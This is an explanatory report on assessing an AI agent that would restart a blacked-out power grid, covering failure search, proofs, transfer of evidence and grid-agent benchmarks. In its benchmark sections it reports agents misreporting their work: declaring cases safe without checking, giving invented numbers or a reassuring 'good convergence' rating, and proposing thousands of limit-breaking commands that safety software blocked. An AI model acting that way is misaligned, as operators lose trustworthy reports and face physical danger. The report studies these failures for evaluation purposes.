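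*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and describes the last as important for certification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification, the search for a failure, tends to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored. The method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) performs all three tasks together, because estimating the probability requires finding failures. But the method requires knowing how likely the different operating conditions are.

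An assessor can still check how well a search works by having engineers plant known faults in a copy of the agent or the simulated grid and count how many the search finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, an empty result on the real agent has some value, but if it finds only 4, an empty result has almost none. Engineers can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, so the check gives little evidence of how well the search finds unfamiliar ones.

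### Proving that no failure is possible

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no number of simulations can do. Suppose a generator's controller tries to hold a line at 412 kilovolts, and protection trips the line at 440. Let x be the voltage's deviation from 412. At each step of the restart, the controller removes a fifth of the deviation, and switching adds a disturbance w of up to 4 kilovolts in either direction:

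next x = 0.8x + w, where w lies between −4 and 4.

The reachable set contains every value that x could take. If the deviation is at most 10 kilovolts at the start, it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 4 = 12 after one step, 13.6 after two and 14.9 after three. This bound keeps rising towards 20 but never passes it. The voltage therefore stays below 432 kilovolts whatever the order of the disturbances, and the line can't trip.

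A barrier certificate gives the same result without following each step. It is a function that is zero or negative in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and cannot go from zero or below to a positive value in any step. In this example, B(x) = |x| − 20 works. If the deviation is at most 20, the next one is at most 0.8 × 20 + 4 = 20. The voltage starts within this range and the trip point is outside it, so the voltage can never reach the trip point.

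Real grids have thousands of variables, and the equations change each time a breaker opens or closes. To keep the calculation manageable, programs usually enclose the reachable set in a simpler, larger shape. If this shape includes unsafe states that the grid can't reach, the proof fails even if the grid is safe. Sitorus and colleagues describe a general trade-off between formal proofs, which are exhaustive but hard to scale, and simulation, which scales but is incomplete.

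The agent's language model is even harder to describe with equations like these. Engineers can avoid having to describe the model by proving that every sequence of permitted commands is safe and using run-time checks to block all other commands.

### What the proof assumes

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold there. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and sorted the assumptions into 14 kinds. The table applies five of these kinds to the voltage proof.

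| Kind of assumption | In the voltage proof | How a restart could break it |
|---|---|---|
| System abstraction | The controller always removes a fifth of the deviation | The generator reaches its limit and can't correct further |
| Environment | Switching adds at most 4 kilovolts | A large block of customers suddenly disconnects |
| Starting state | The deviation is at most 10 kilovolts | An earlier mistake has already raised the voltage |
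| Timing | The controller acts between switching steps | The agent sends commands too quickly |
| Sensing | The controller reads the voltage correctly | A measuring device gives a false value |

Of the assumptions the survey counted, 53.8 percent were about modelling and only 8.5 percent were about sensing and perception. Li and colleagues suggest that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. Both gaps are serious for a restart, because measurements go missing and the agent may have to recover from its own mistakes. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, partly because the survey excluded research on human interaction.

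A small error in an assumption can make a proof's conclusion false, even though the mathematics is still valid. If switching can add 6 kilovolts instead of 4, the limit on the deviation rises towards 30, and the line could trip at the eleventh step.

Engineers can use the same calculation to find how much error the proof tolerates. Here the line is safe as long as each disturbance stays below 5.6 kilovolts, because 5.6 / 0.2 = 28. They can then look for anything that could add 5.6 kilovolts in one step and, where possible, measure switching's effect on the real line.

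### Cheaper proofs about software

Proving properties of software now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast a large fall in the cost of verification. A language model's mistakes are tolerable in this work because a small, separate program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones.

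According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs run from 239 test entry points finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover only inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux.

A modelled processor is a reasonable basis for a proof because manufacturers build real processors to a published specification. A city's electricity demand has no such specification, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from measurements, and they have none from a restart in this region.

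Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, which does this work commercially, but their point follows from how proofs work. Suppose Claude proved that the restart agent's command software never joins two islands unless their reported voltages match. The proof would be useful, but if one of the reported voltages were false, the software could follow its rule and still connect two islands whose actual voltages didn't match.

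### Conditions nobody has thought of

All these methods depend on people to say which conditions can occur. A log can give some idea of how many kinds of event are still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds of event that appear exactly once:

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen once / number of recorded events.

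Suppose a utility has recorded 200 faults, and 18 of them are of a kind that appears only once. The probability that the next fault will be of a new kind is about 18/200, or 9 percent. This is because a record picked at random from the log has an 18 in 200 chance of being unlike any of the other 199, in which case it would have looked new.

The estimate is rough with so few records. If another ten kinds appear exactly twice, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The result also depends on how finely the utility sorts its faults. Filing every breaker fault under one heading produces fewer kinds seen once than separating them by cause, so the utility should fix the categories before counting. The estimate also doesn't indicate whether a new kind of event would be dangerous.

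Most importantly, the records have to come from the target setting. Suppose the 200 faults come from normal operation, while half of all problems in a restart involve cold load, inrush current or weak islands, none of which appear in the log. The next problem in a restart then has at least a 50 percent chance of being new, not the 9 percent estimated from the log. Collecting more routine faults would make the estimate even less accurate for a restart. With 20,000 records and 20 kinds seen once, it would fall to 0.1 percent, while the true figure would still be at least 50 percent.

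With no records from restarts, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The six disturbances that CIGRE's working group lists hardly help. If each had a different main cause, the estimate for the next one would be 6 / 6, or 100 percent. Simulated restarts can't replace the missing records either. A simulator with 40 types of fault will eventually produce each of them many times, and the estimate will fall to zero because the simulator has no new types left to produce.

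### The five coverage arguments compared

The table compares search and proof with the previous section's methods of listing, combination testing and sampling. In the table, "simulator" means a credible model of the physical response, so a sandbox with the control software may be available even when a simulator is not. For a proof, "zero failures" means that engineers completed the proof.

| | Listing | Combinations | Sampling | Search | Proof |
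|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs needed** | Scenarios and a way to run them | Factors, their values and a way to run the tests | Realistic proportions of conditions and a simulator | A margin, input ranges and a simulator | Equations, and limits on starting states and disturbances |
| **What zero failures shows** | The agent handled the listed scenarios | No covered pair or larger set of values always causes failure | An upper bound on the failure probability | The search found nothing within its budget | Failure is impossible in the model |
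| **Main untested assumption** | The list includes the dangerous scenarios | Few factors combine to cause any one failure | The proportions match real use | The search would have reached any failure that exists | The equations and limits hold in reality |
| **Left without a simulator** | Expert review and tests of parts | Sandbox tests of commands | Comparison with past decisions | Sandbox search for forbidden commands | Proofs about software |
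| **Left without a log** | The full test, with no frequencies | The full test, with no frequencies | A probability based on assumed proportions | Failures, with no reliable ranking by likelihood | A proof with limits set by judgement |
| **Left without both** | Expert review and tests of parts | Sandbox tests of commands | No estimate | Sandbox search for forbidden commands | Proofs about software |

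Success with several methods is less reassuring if they all use the same physical model. If the model leaves out cold load pickup, the agent could pass the listed scenarios, the pairwise tests and the random samples. A search could also find no failures, and engineers could complete a proof, but all five results would be wrong because of the same omission.

For the grid restart, the assessor has no log, and the simulator is credible for only some steps. Combination tests and searches are a good start, because any failure they find is useful even if nobody knows how likely it is. Engineers can try to prove narrow claims, such as the one about line voltage, for steps where they can measure the disturbances. The assessor can also sample complete restarts under several assumed sets of proportions. If the agent fails too often under a plausible set, that is a reason to refuse approval.

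For the wildfire evacuation, planners have a traffic simulator fitted to commuters and no log of past evacuations. Sampling departure times from commuter data would give a precise estimate for commuters rather than evacuees. A search is more useful if it varies the drivers' behaviour as well as the traffic. It might show that the agent's signal plan works until 15 percent of drivers ignore red lights. Planners would then know what they most need to find out about drivers. They could also prove that the signal software never gives green lights to two conflicting streams of traffic. That proof doesn't need a model of drivers, but it doesn't show that the city will empty in time.

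The insulin pump has plenty of records, but they come from other patients or from this patient's old treatment. Suppose engineers prove that the pump can't deliver more than 1.5 units of extra insulin over four hours. If one unit lowers the patient's blood sugar by 50 milligrams per decilitre, a reading of 180 would fall to 105, which is safe. Failing kidneys clear insulin more slowly, so one unit might lower it by 100 instead, and the reading would fall to 30, which could leave the patient unconscious. The proof about the pump is correct in both cases. A search over insulin sensitivities could find the value at which the dose becomes dangerous, but only measurements from this patient can show whether their sensitivity is above or below it.

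## Carrying evidence from one setting to another

Like the insulin records, which come from other patients, almost all the evidence an assessor can collect about the restart agent comes from another setting. The source setting is where someone gathered the evidence, such as a simulator, another country's blackout or the agent's routine work. The target setting is where the agent will act. A transfer assumption is a claim about how source and target are alike that must be true for the evidence to carry over. Assessors often make these assumptions without writing them down, so nobody can check them.

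### Reweighting for a known difference

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a population that they can only observe. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result would be wrong for New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can keep the Los Angeles effects and weight them by New York's ages:

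P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z.

Here y is the outcome, x is the action and z is the condition that differs, in this case age. The asterisk marks the target, and do(x) means that someone imposes the action, as in an experiment. Observed cases alone could mislead, because operators might reconnect large blocks of customers only on easy days.

The same formula works for one part of the restart agent's job. Suppose another utility has used the agent to reconnect districts after local outages, and a reconnection fails if the returning demand trips the supply again. The agent fails in 0.5 percent of reconnections in mild weather and 3 percent in freezing weather. Only 10 percent of that utility's outages happened in freezing weather, so its overall failure rate was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 percent. In the target region, half of outages happen in freezing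 weather, so the expected rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 percent. An assessor with a limit of 1 percent would therefore refuse the agent after reweighting, even though the other utility's overall rate was within the limit.

The calculation depends on choosing the right z. If the utility had recorded the month instead of the temperature, the assessor might weight by month, but January could be freezing in the source region and mild in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of using language skills as a proxy for unrecorded age. If people in the two cities acquire those skills at different ages, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with equal skills may differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment.

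A condition that the agent changes needs different weights. For example, the number of working measurements affects whether a restart succeeds, and the agent can reduce that number by switching off equipment to save a substation's batteries. The weights then have to reflect how many measurements work in the target region after the agent has acted, but a region that has never had a restart has no data on this.

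Pearl and Bareinboim have researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between source and target. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, the source provides no usable information. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", but the diagram makes both explicit.

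Marking the weather as a difference between the settings doesn't prevent the reconnection results from carrying over, because the target region has temperature records. The frequency's response also needs a mark, because the source districts returned to a large grid, while in a restart the same districts would return to a small island. Reweighting can't correct for this, because no source case involved a weak grid. Pearl and Bareinboim proved that an effect carries over only if researchers can estimate every part that depends on a marked difference by observing the target without intervening. Nobody can observe the island's response before the island exists, so that part has to come from a physical model.

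### Similar inputs that need different answers

Some of the agent's work consists of yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a surge of current is a fault. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) set a limit on how often a classifier, a program that makes such judgements, can be wrong in a new setting:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ.

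The full version adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a sample. Researchers can approximate the distance by training a second program to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate ranges from close to 0, if the program does no better than guessing, to 2, if it always succeeds. This requires example inputs from both settings but not the correct answers.

The last term, λ, is the combined error, in source and target, of the single rule that does best across both. It is large when similar inputs need different answers. For example, a harmless inrush current during a restart can look like a fault. Suppose a classifier uses only the size of the current, and 98 percent of surges of a given size are faults on the normal grid, while 98 percent are harmless in a restart. A classifier that always answers "fault" has a source error of 2 percent and a target error of 98 percent.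 The surges are the same size in both settings, so the distance is 0. Any fixed answer has an error of 2 percent in one setting and 98 percent in the other, so λ is 1. The limit is then 0.02 + 0 + 1 = 1.02, which is correct but useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough of these, there would be little need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers on reviews of one type of product to recognise favourable reviews of clothing. They could treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for a book and a coat. Classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing, as the theory predicts. The limit was too loose to use as an error estimate. For books and DVDs, the distance alone added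 well over 50 percentage points to it, while guessing would be wrong about half the time.

Their theory also limits the value of source data. With figures close to those of their experiment, about 3,130 labelled reviews from the target would make source reviews worthless, however many there were. Past that point, the error from using the wrong kind of review outweighs the gain from having more of them. A restart assessor, by contrast, has plenty of source data but no target answers. Even the distance between source and target is uncertain, because the only measurements of a restart in this region come from a simulator.

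### Actions missing from the log

Off-policy evaluation uses a log of one decision-maker's decisions to estimate how well a new decision-maker would do. The standard method weights each logged outcome by the probability that the new decision-maker would take the action that led to it, divided by the probability that the old one took it.

Suppose a log has 100 similar local outages. Operators tried to restore supply through line A in 80 of them and failed 4 times. They tried line B in the other 20 and also failed 4 times. The agent would choose A in 40 percent of such outages and B in 60 percent. Each failure is weighted by the agent's rate of choosing that line divided by the operators' rate, which gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for B. The agent's estimated failure rate is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 3) / 100 = 14 percent.

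Now suppose an updated agent would choose A in 40 percent of outages, B in 30 percent and a third line, C, which operators never used, in the remaining 30 percent. The weight for B falls to 1.5, and the estimate becomes (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.5) / 100 = 8 percent. The agent appears safer only because it has moved some of its choices to C, which has no recorded failures. If C always failed, the true rate would be 38 percent.

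The method therefore requires common support, meaning that in each situation, the old decision-maker must sometimes have taken each action the new one might take. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, point out that this fails whenever the old decision-maker always made the same choice in a given situation. Well-run control rooms often work that way because operators follow a written procedure, so their logs may contain only one action for each situation.

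An assessor can fill the gap only with further assumptions. The assessor could fit a model to the recorded actions and use it to predict the missing ones, but this requires an assumption that Khan, Saveski and Ugander call "strong and unverifiable" in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023). They calculate a range instead of a single figure. In the example, assuming only that C fails between 0 and 100 percent of the time gives a range of 8 to 38 percent.

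A narrower range requires an assumption about how quickly outcomes change with conditions. Suppose operators have connected a block only to islands of at least 200 MW, and the connection failed 2 percent of the time at 200 MW. If the failure rate rises by at most 1 percentage point for every 10 MW less, it is no more than 7 percent at 150 MW. If it can rise by 5 points, the upper limit is 27 percent. The log has no connections below 200 MW, so it can't show which assumption is right there, and an abrupt change such as a generator tripping would violate both. Khan and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several values for the maximum rate of change, which at least shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

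Natsubori and colleagues instead borrow logs from other places, such as hospitals that have used a treatment the target hospital has not. Their method groups similar places, estimates what they have in common from the pooled logs, and adjusts the estimate for the target with a fitted model. In an experiment with video recommendations, it stayed accurate even when the target's log had no record of 80 percent of the actions. With only one target record per action, the best rival method's squared error was almost seven times as large. The estimate is unbiased if the model correctly predicts how outcomes differ between places, but the researchers do not expect this in practice. The experiment also favoured borrowing, because the simulated places differed in their mix of users and in how they chose videos, but a given user responded to a given video in the same way everywhere. Two power grids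 may respond differently to the same switching command.

A more cautious approach keeps the agent close to what people have already done. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, using records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Each hour, their program recommended whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four settings. They sorted the children's recorded conditions into 100 groups, and the program could favour a change only if clinicians had made it at least five times in the same group. Otherwise it followed the clinicians' usual practice.

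Without this restriction, the program chose differently from clinicians 68 percent of the time and had the best estimated score, −0.18. With it, disagreement fell to 20 percent and the estimated score fell to −3.04, still better than the −4.32 for a program that imitated clinicians. The −0.18 is the least trustworthy of these scores because similar models fitted to the same records both chose the actions and scored them. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues state that neither the estimated score nor agreement with clinicians establishes safety, and they call for prospective studies before any clinical use.

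The restriction works because the clinicians' record is a reasonable fallback. For the transplant patient's insulin pump, the program would nearly always return to the usual dosing, which may be wrong for failing kidneys. The restart agent could fall back on the region's written restoration plan, but nobody has carried out that plan either.

### A target no worse than the source

These methods are most useful with a large log or an experiment, but an assessor may have only a clean record in one setting and a reason to think the next will be no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) extend conservative Bayesian inference (the worst-case method of updating confidence from the second section) to this situation in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They argue that current practice tends either to reuse the old record in full or to discard it.

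Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The unknown failure probabilities per driving scenario are X_A in winter and X_B in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

- With probability 0.8, X_A is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With probability 0.8, X_B is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With probability 0.9, X_B is no greater than X_A.

The last belief is the "no worse than the existing system" assumption. The claim to support is that X_B is at most 1 in 1,000. After clean records in both seasons, the method finds the joint prior that satisfies all three beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

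Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, their confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899, where it levels off.

A simplified version shows why. In it, each failure probability is either low (1 in 10,000) or high (just over 1 in 1,000). The starting percentages in the table are consistent with all three beliefs.

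| Winter | Summer | Before any driving | After 200 clean summer scenarios | After another 1,000 clean winter scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 70% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| High | Low | 10% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Low | High | 10% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| High | High | 10% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| **Confidence in the summer claim** | | **80%** | **82.7%** | **86.3%** |

The winter record makes both cases in which the car is unsafe in winter less likely. It doesn't help distinguish between the two cases in which the car is safe in winter, and the probability that the car is safe in winter but unsafe in summer rises from 8.6 to 9.7 percent. Even with an unlimited winter record, those two cases would both remain, and confidence in the summer claim would reach only 89.3 percent.

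The table also casts doubt on the published figures. Its percentages fit all the stated beliefs, so the guaranteed confidence cannot be higher than 82.7 percent without the winter record or 86.3 percent with it. The same beliefs also allow less favourable values, which reduce the second figure to about 84.7 percent. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the difference is hard to explain. An assessor should recalculate before relying on the published 0.899, but the levelling off does not depend on the exact numbers.

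For a restart, the assessor would have no clean record in the target. With the same beliefs, the assessor could then guarantee no more than 70 / 80 = 87.5 percent, even with an unlimited source record. That is short of the 95 percent in the restart claim, which would require raising confidence in the "no worse" assumption from 0.9 to at least 0.96.

An earlier calculation by Zhao and colleagues shows how much more testing may be needed when the assessor doubts the assumption. Suppose the car in the second section drove its 69 million miles without a death in City A, which supports the claim that it is at least as safe there as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no further miles in City B to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the car needs about 19 million miles, and if 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure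 is far more than City A required, because the assessor began with a strong belief about safety in City A but had only a comparison with City A for City B.

In the same calculation, a longer clean record in City A can eventually reduce confidence in City B. A nearly perfect record fits best with City A being unusually easy, and in the worst case, City B is more dangerous when City A is unusually easy.

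### What could justify the 0.9

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their assumed value of 0.9 on exposure to adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility. These make up 14 percent of scenarios in winter and 9 percent in summer. The comparison supports the assumption, but they do not calculate 0.9 from these percentages. They plan to connect the two in later work.

Failure rates can rise even when adverse scenarios become less frequent. Suppose the car fails in 0.5 percent of adverse scenarios and 0.01 percent of others, giving a failure rate of about 0.08 percent in winter and 0.05 percent in summer. But if summer scenarios include low sun that blinds the cameras, and the car fails in 1 percent of adverse summer scenarios, the summer rate is about 0.10 percent. This is higher than the winter rate even though adverse scenarios are rarer, so the assumption would be false. Pearl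 and Bareinboim's diagram would be missing the mark showing that the car responds differently to adverse conditions in summer.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), which evaluates robots trained on human demonstrations, says that people's intuition about which new settings will harm a robot's performance is often unreliable. The paper offers this as a reason for its approach, not as a measured result. It runs the robot in the new setting and calculates a lower limit on the robot's success rate from a small number of trials. An assessor of the restart agent can't run such trials.

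Restarting a grid after a blackout is harder than routine grid work, so the assumption that the target setting is no harder than the source would be false. The assessor needs a source at least as hard as the restart. In a simulator, engineers can give the agent less battery charge, larger cold loads and more missing measurements than they expect in a real blackout. They can then use temperature records, battery tests and line surveys to show separately that each real condition should be no worse than the simulated one. If the simulator leaves out an effect, making the known conditions harsher may not make up for it.

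The assessor can also check how well the experts make such comparisons. Before each local outage test or plant start-up, the experts could say whether the agent will find it harder than an earlier one, and the utility could record whether they were right. By the zero-failure formula, 29 correct judgements in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that they are right at least 90 percent of the time. But this evidence also comes from a source setting. People who judge routine outages well may be worse at judging a blackout, so the record supports the 0.9 only if their skill carries over.

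### The comparison with human operators

Control-room staff qualify through exams, simulator exercises and supervised shifts. Utilities put them in charge of restarting a blacked-out region, even though most have never done it. If evidence from other settings is enough for people, it may seem unfair to refuse an agent that has passed the same exams and completed far more simulated restarts.

Driver licensing tests provide little direct evidence of safety. If a learner handles 100 traffic situations without a serious mistake, the zero-failure formula shows only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 3 percent per situation. The test is acceptable because there is extensive accident data on people who passed it before. Experience with those drivers has tested the transfer assumption, that a new driver will be like earlier ones, on a vast scale. There is no comparable group of earlier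 restart agents.

Control rooms use checklists, shift changes and repeated-back instructions because operators are known to tire, skip steps and see what they expect to see. An exam designed for people does not test abilities that nearly all people have, such as noticing that a screen has frozen. Passing it is therefore weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a person, because the model may answer expert questions correctly and still miss something that no examiner thought to test.

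These replies are weaker for a restart than for ordinary work. Most of the long record of human operation comes from grids that were already running. Human operators directed the Iberian restart, and islands collapsed in several areas during it. An assessor therefore can't treat the human failure rate as known and low while treating the agent's as unknown. Estimates of both rates rely on evidence from other settings, although the assumption that this evidence carries over has more support for people.

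Copies of one agent can share a flaw, which makes them more likely than separate human teams to fail together. In the example, the neighbouring region has also lost power. If each region's restart has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000 double blackouts. If both regions use the same agent and a shared flaw causes the failures, that figure could be as high as 1 in 100. When both restarts fail, neither region can supply the other. Human teams are not fully independent either, since they may have learned from the same manual. However, engineers who find a flaw in one copy of an agent can correct them all, whereas each human operator has to learn the lesson separately.

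The utility can make the comparison fairer by giving human teams and the agent the same simulated restarts. It would then need to show only that the agent is no worse than the people it would replace. Some simulator errors would affect both sides about equally, but others would not. In a real blackout, a technician at a substation might call to say that a breaker shown as open is actually closed. A simulation without such calls would deprive the human team of information it normally relies on, and would not test whether the agent would act on the technician's report or the screen display.

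## Testing how the agent behaves in substitute environments

Evaluators can add the technician's call to a simulated restart by having someone play the technician. Correcting the simulator's physics is harder, but many questions about the agent don't depend on exact physics. If two readings of the same voltage disagree, for example, evaluators can check whether the agent notices, telephones the substation and waits. They can also check whether it stays within its authority and asks for help, rather than continuing, when it can't find a safe next step.

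### Grid tasks that a solver can check

Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks, in which an agent works on a model grid through engineering software. A program then recalculates the physics, so a convincing explanation can't hide a wrong answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of task this way and does not score the agent's explanation. Its scoring programs use simplified formulas and models, not full simulators, and they can be wrong. Trashchenkov treated any task that every agent failed as a sign of a faulty test, and one such task exposed an error in a scoring program.

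In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) gave six language models access to a power-flow solver. All six solved a standard optimisation problem on a 118-node test grid. The researchers then asked the models for the five lines whose loss would do the most harm. Five models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137 percent, while the sixth listed one different line and reported 165 percent. There was no reference answer, so the five models that agreed may have been wrong.

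In a sample session, the solver reported success and the automatic checks found no violations, but demand was 4,242 MW and generation only 3,868 MW. The agent pointed out the 374 MW difference and suggested ways to investigate it. A restart agent needs to do the same, since 374 MW is more than the entire 300 MW island in the earlier example. However, the agent also rated the solution's convergence as good, which could reassure an operator who read only that line.

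*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs of failures in a model power grid. The grid has 46 branches (lines and transformers), so there are 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could check only 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 it ranked worst. GPT-5.5, the best language model in the study, found 30 percent of the true worst 20 on average. A simple program that started with the most heavily loaded branches found 52 percent, and random choice found 8 percent. Another model, Command-R, found 13 percent but received credit for only 2 percent because it usually ended without submitting a report. No language model tried to reduce the danger, although the tools allowed it.

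The study also measures false-safe conclusions, in which an agent omits a dangerous case or reports it without checking it. A restart agent would make a similar mistake if it declared a line ready to energise without running the calculation. But this benchmark calculates only steady power flows and leaves out voltage and reactive power, which cause much of the trouble in a restart.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) used simulators that show how a grid responds over time. In one task, an agent ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the worst three and tested remedies. In ten attempts each, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the whole procedure every time, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed it seven times, and a small open model never did. The simulated grid was already running before each short circuit, so the task doesn't cover a weak island that the agent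 has built up itself.

Agents often fail even when they have the information they need. *PowerBench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, found this in many of its failed runs. It reports that models did reasonably well on single devices but struggled to combine evidence from several. Rojas and colleagues built an agent to correct grid cases with limit violations, and it fully repaired 17 of 39. They argue that evaluators should also score safe failure, which means returning a clear failure message instead of invented numbers. For a restart, what the agent reports in the 22 cases it did not fully repair may matter more than the 17 repairs.

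### Environments acted out by a language model

Solvers don't simulate people, and building a realistic copy of every tool is slow. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided that work with ToolEmu, which used one language model to simulate the tools by generating a plausible reply to each of the agent's commands. Another model judged whether the agent had done something risky. Human reviewers judged that about 69 percent of the failures ToolEmu found could happen in reality.

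A language model can simulate an e-mail account well enough, but the voltages it makes up may not obey the laws of physics. In a simulated restart, it is better suited to playing substation staff who are busy, mistaken or slow to answer, while a solver calculates the electrical values. Its messages may still sound artificial, and Anthropic, which uses a language model to create test situations for its own models, warns that such messages can reveal that a situation is simulated.

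### A benchmark with missing and false reports

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) is closer to a restart than most grid benchmarks are, because the agent has to decide what information to collect. It simulates 800 faults on local networks. In each, protection has already isolated the damaged section, and the agent has to restore power to the other customers by operating switches. The agent can request measurements and customer calls, read fault indicators, test a switch, or send a crew to inspect a location, which takes 45 minutes. Each fault appears in five versions, with information ranging from complete and correct reports to sparse ones with many errors.

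The score, called regret, compares the cost of the outage under the agent (C) with the lowest cost a search program found (C\*) and the cost of doing nothing (C₀):

regret = (C − C\*) / (C₀ − C\*).

A regret of 0 means the model did as well as the best known plan, and 1 means it did no better than doing nothing. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Mean, correct reports | Mean, worst reports | Mean, all reports | Exceeded in 5% of runs |
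|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.124 | 1.000* |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.969 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.102 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 1.000* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.111 | 0.873 |

\* Equalled, since regret can't exceed 1.

Every model matched the best known plan in at least half of its runs, and the average regrets come from a small share of runs that went very badly. An agent that is perfect in nine runs out of ten and useless in the tenth has a mean regret of 0.1, which looks good, but nobody should trust that agent with a restart. Two conventional programs also did better than the language models. With noisy reports, their regrets were 0.054 and 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

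Better information would not have prevented most of the bad runs. When the researchers gave the models the true state of the network, mean regret changed by at most 0.045, and two models did slightly worse. Safety software also rejected 15,706 of the models' commands, and a replay showed that 96.4 percent of these would have broken a physical limit. No damage occurred in the simulation because the software blocked them, so an assessor should count each dangerous proposal as a failure of the agent.

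FLARE tests some conditions less thoroughly than their names suggest. In the "stale" condition, the measurements are labelled as 45 minutes old, but the values are current. An agent that ignored the label would do no worse in the test, but in a real restart it might act on a voltage that no longer existed. The simulation also leaves out short-circuit behaviour and imbalance between the three phases of the supply. The models tested are small and much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. FLARE is more useful for showing that assessors should look at the worst runs as well as the average.

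### Varying one component and raising the difficulty

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary also cut the instructions down to a description of the command format. The mean regret of the smallest Qwen model rose by 0.67, while Llama's fell by 0.05. A benchmark result is therefore specific to one combination of model, instructions and tools, and a utility will rarely use the same one.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed designed for this problem that the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Stormbreaker runs language models and agents in simulated power systems and control environments. It offers two procedures, but the announcement gives no results from either.

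In configuration transfer, evaluators change one or more components, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. Suppose a restart agent's sandbox uses short breaker names and the control room uses long ones. Evaluators would run the same blackouts with both sets of names, changing nothing else. If the results match, they can worry less about that difference when they apply the sandbox evidence to the control room. If the agent does much worse with the long names, they have found a difference that matters before the agent faces a real blackout.

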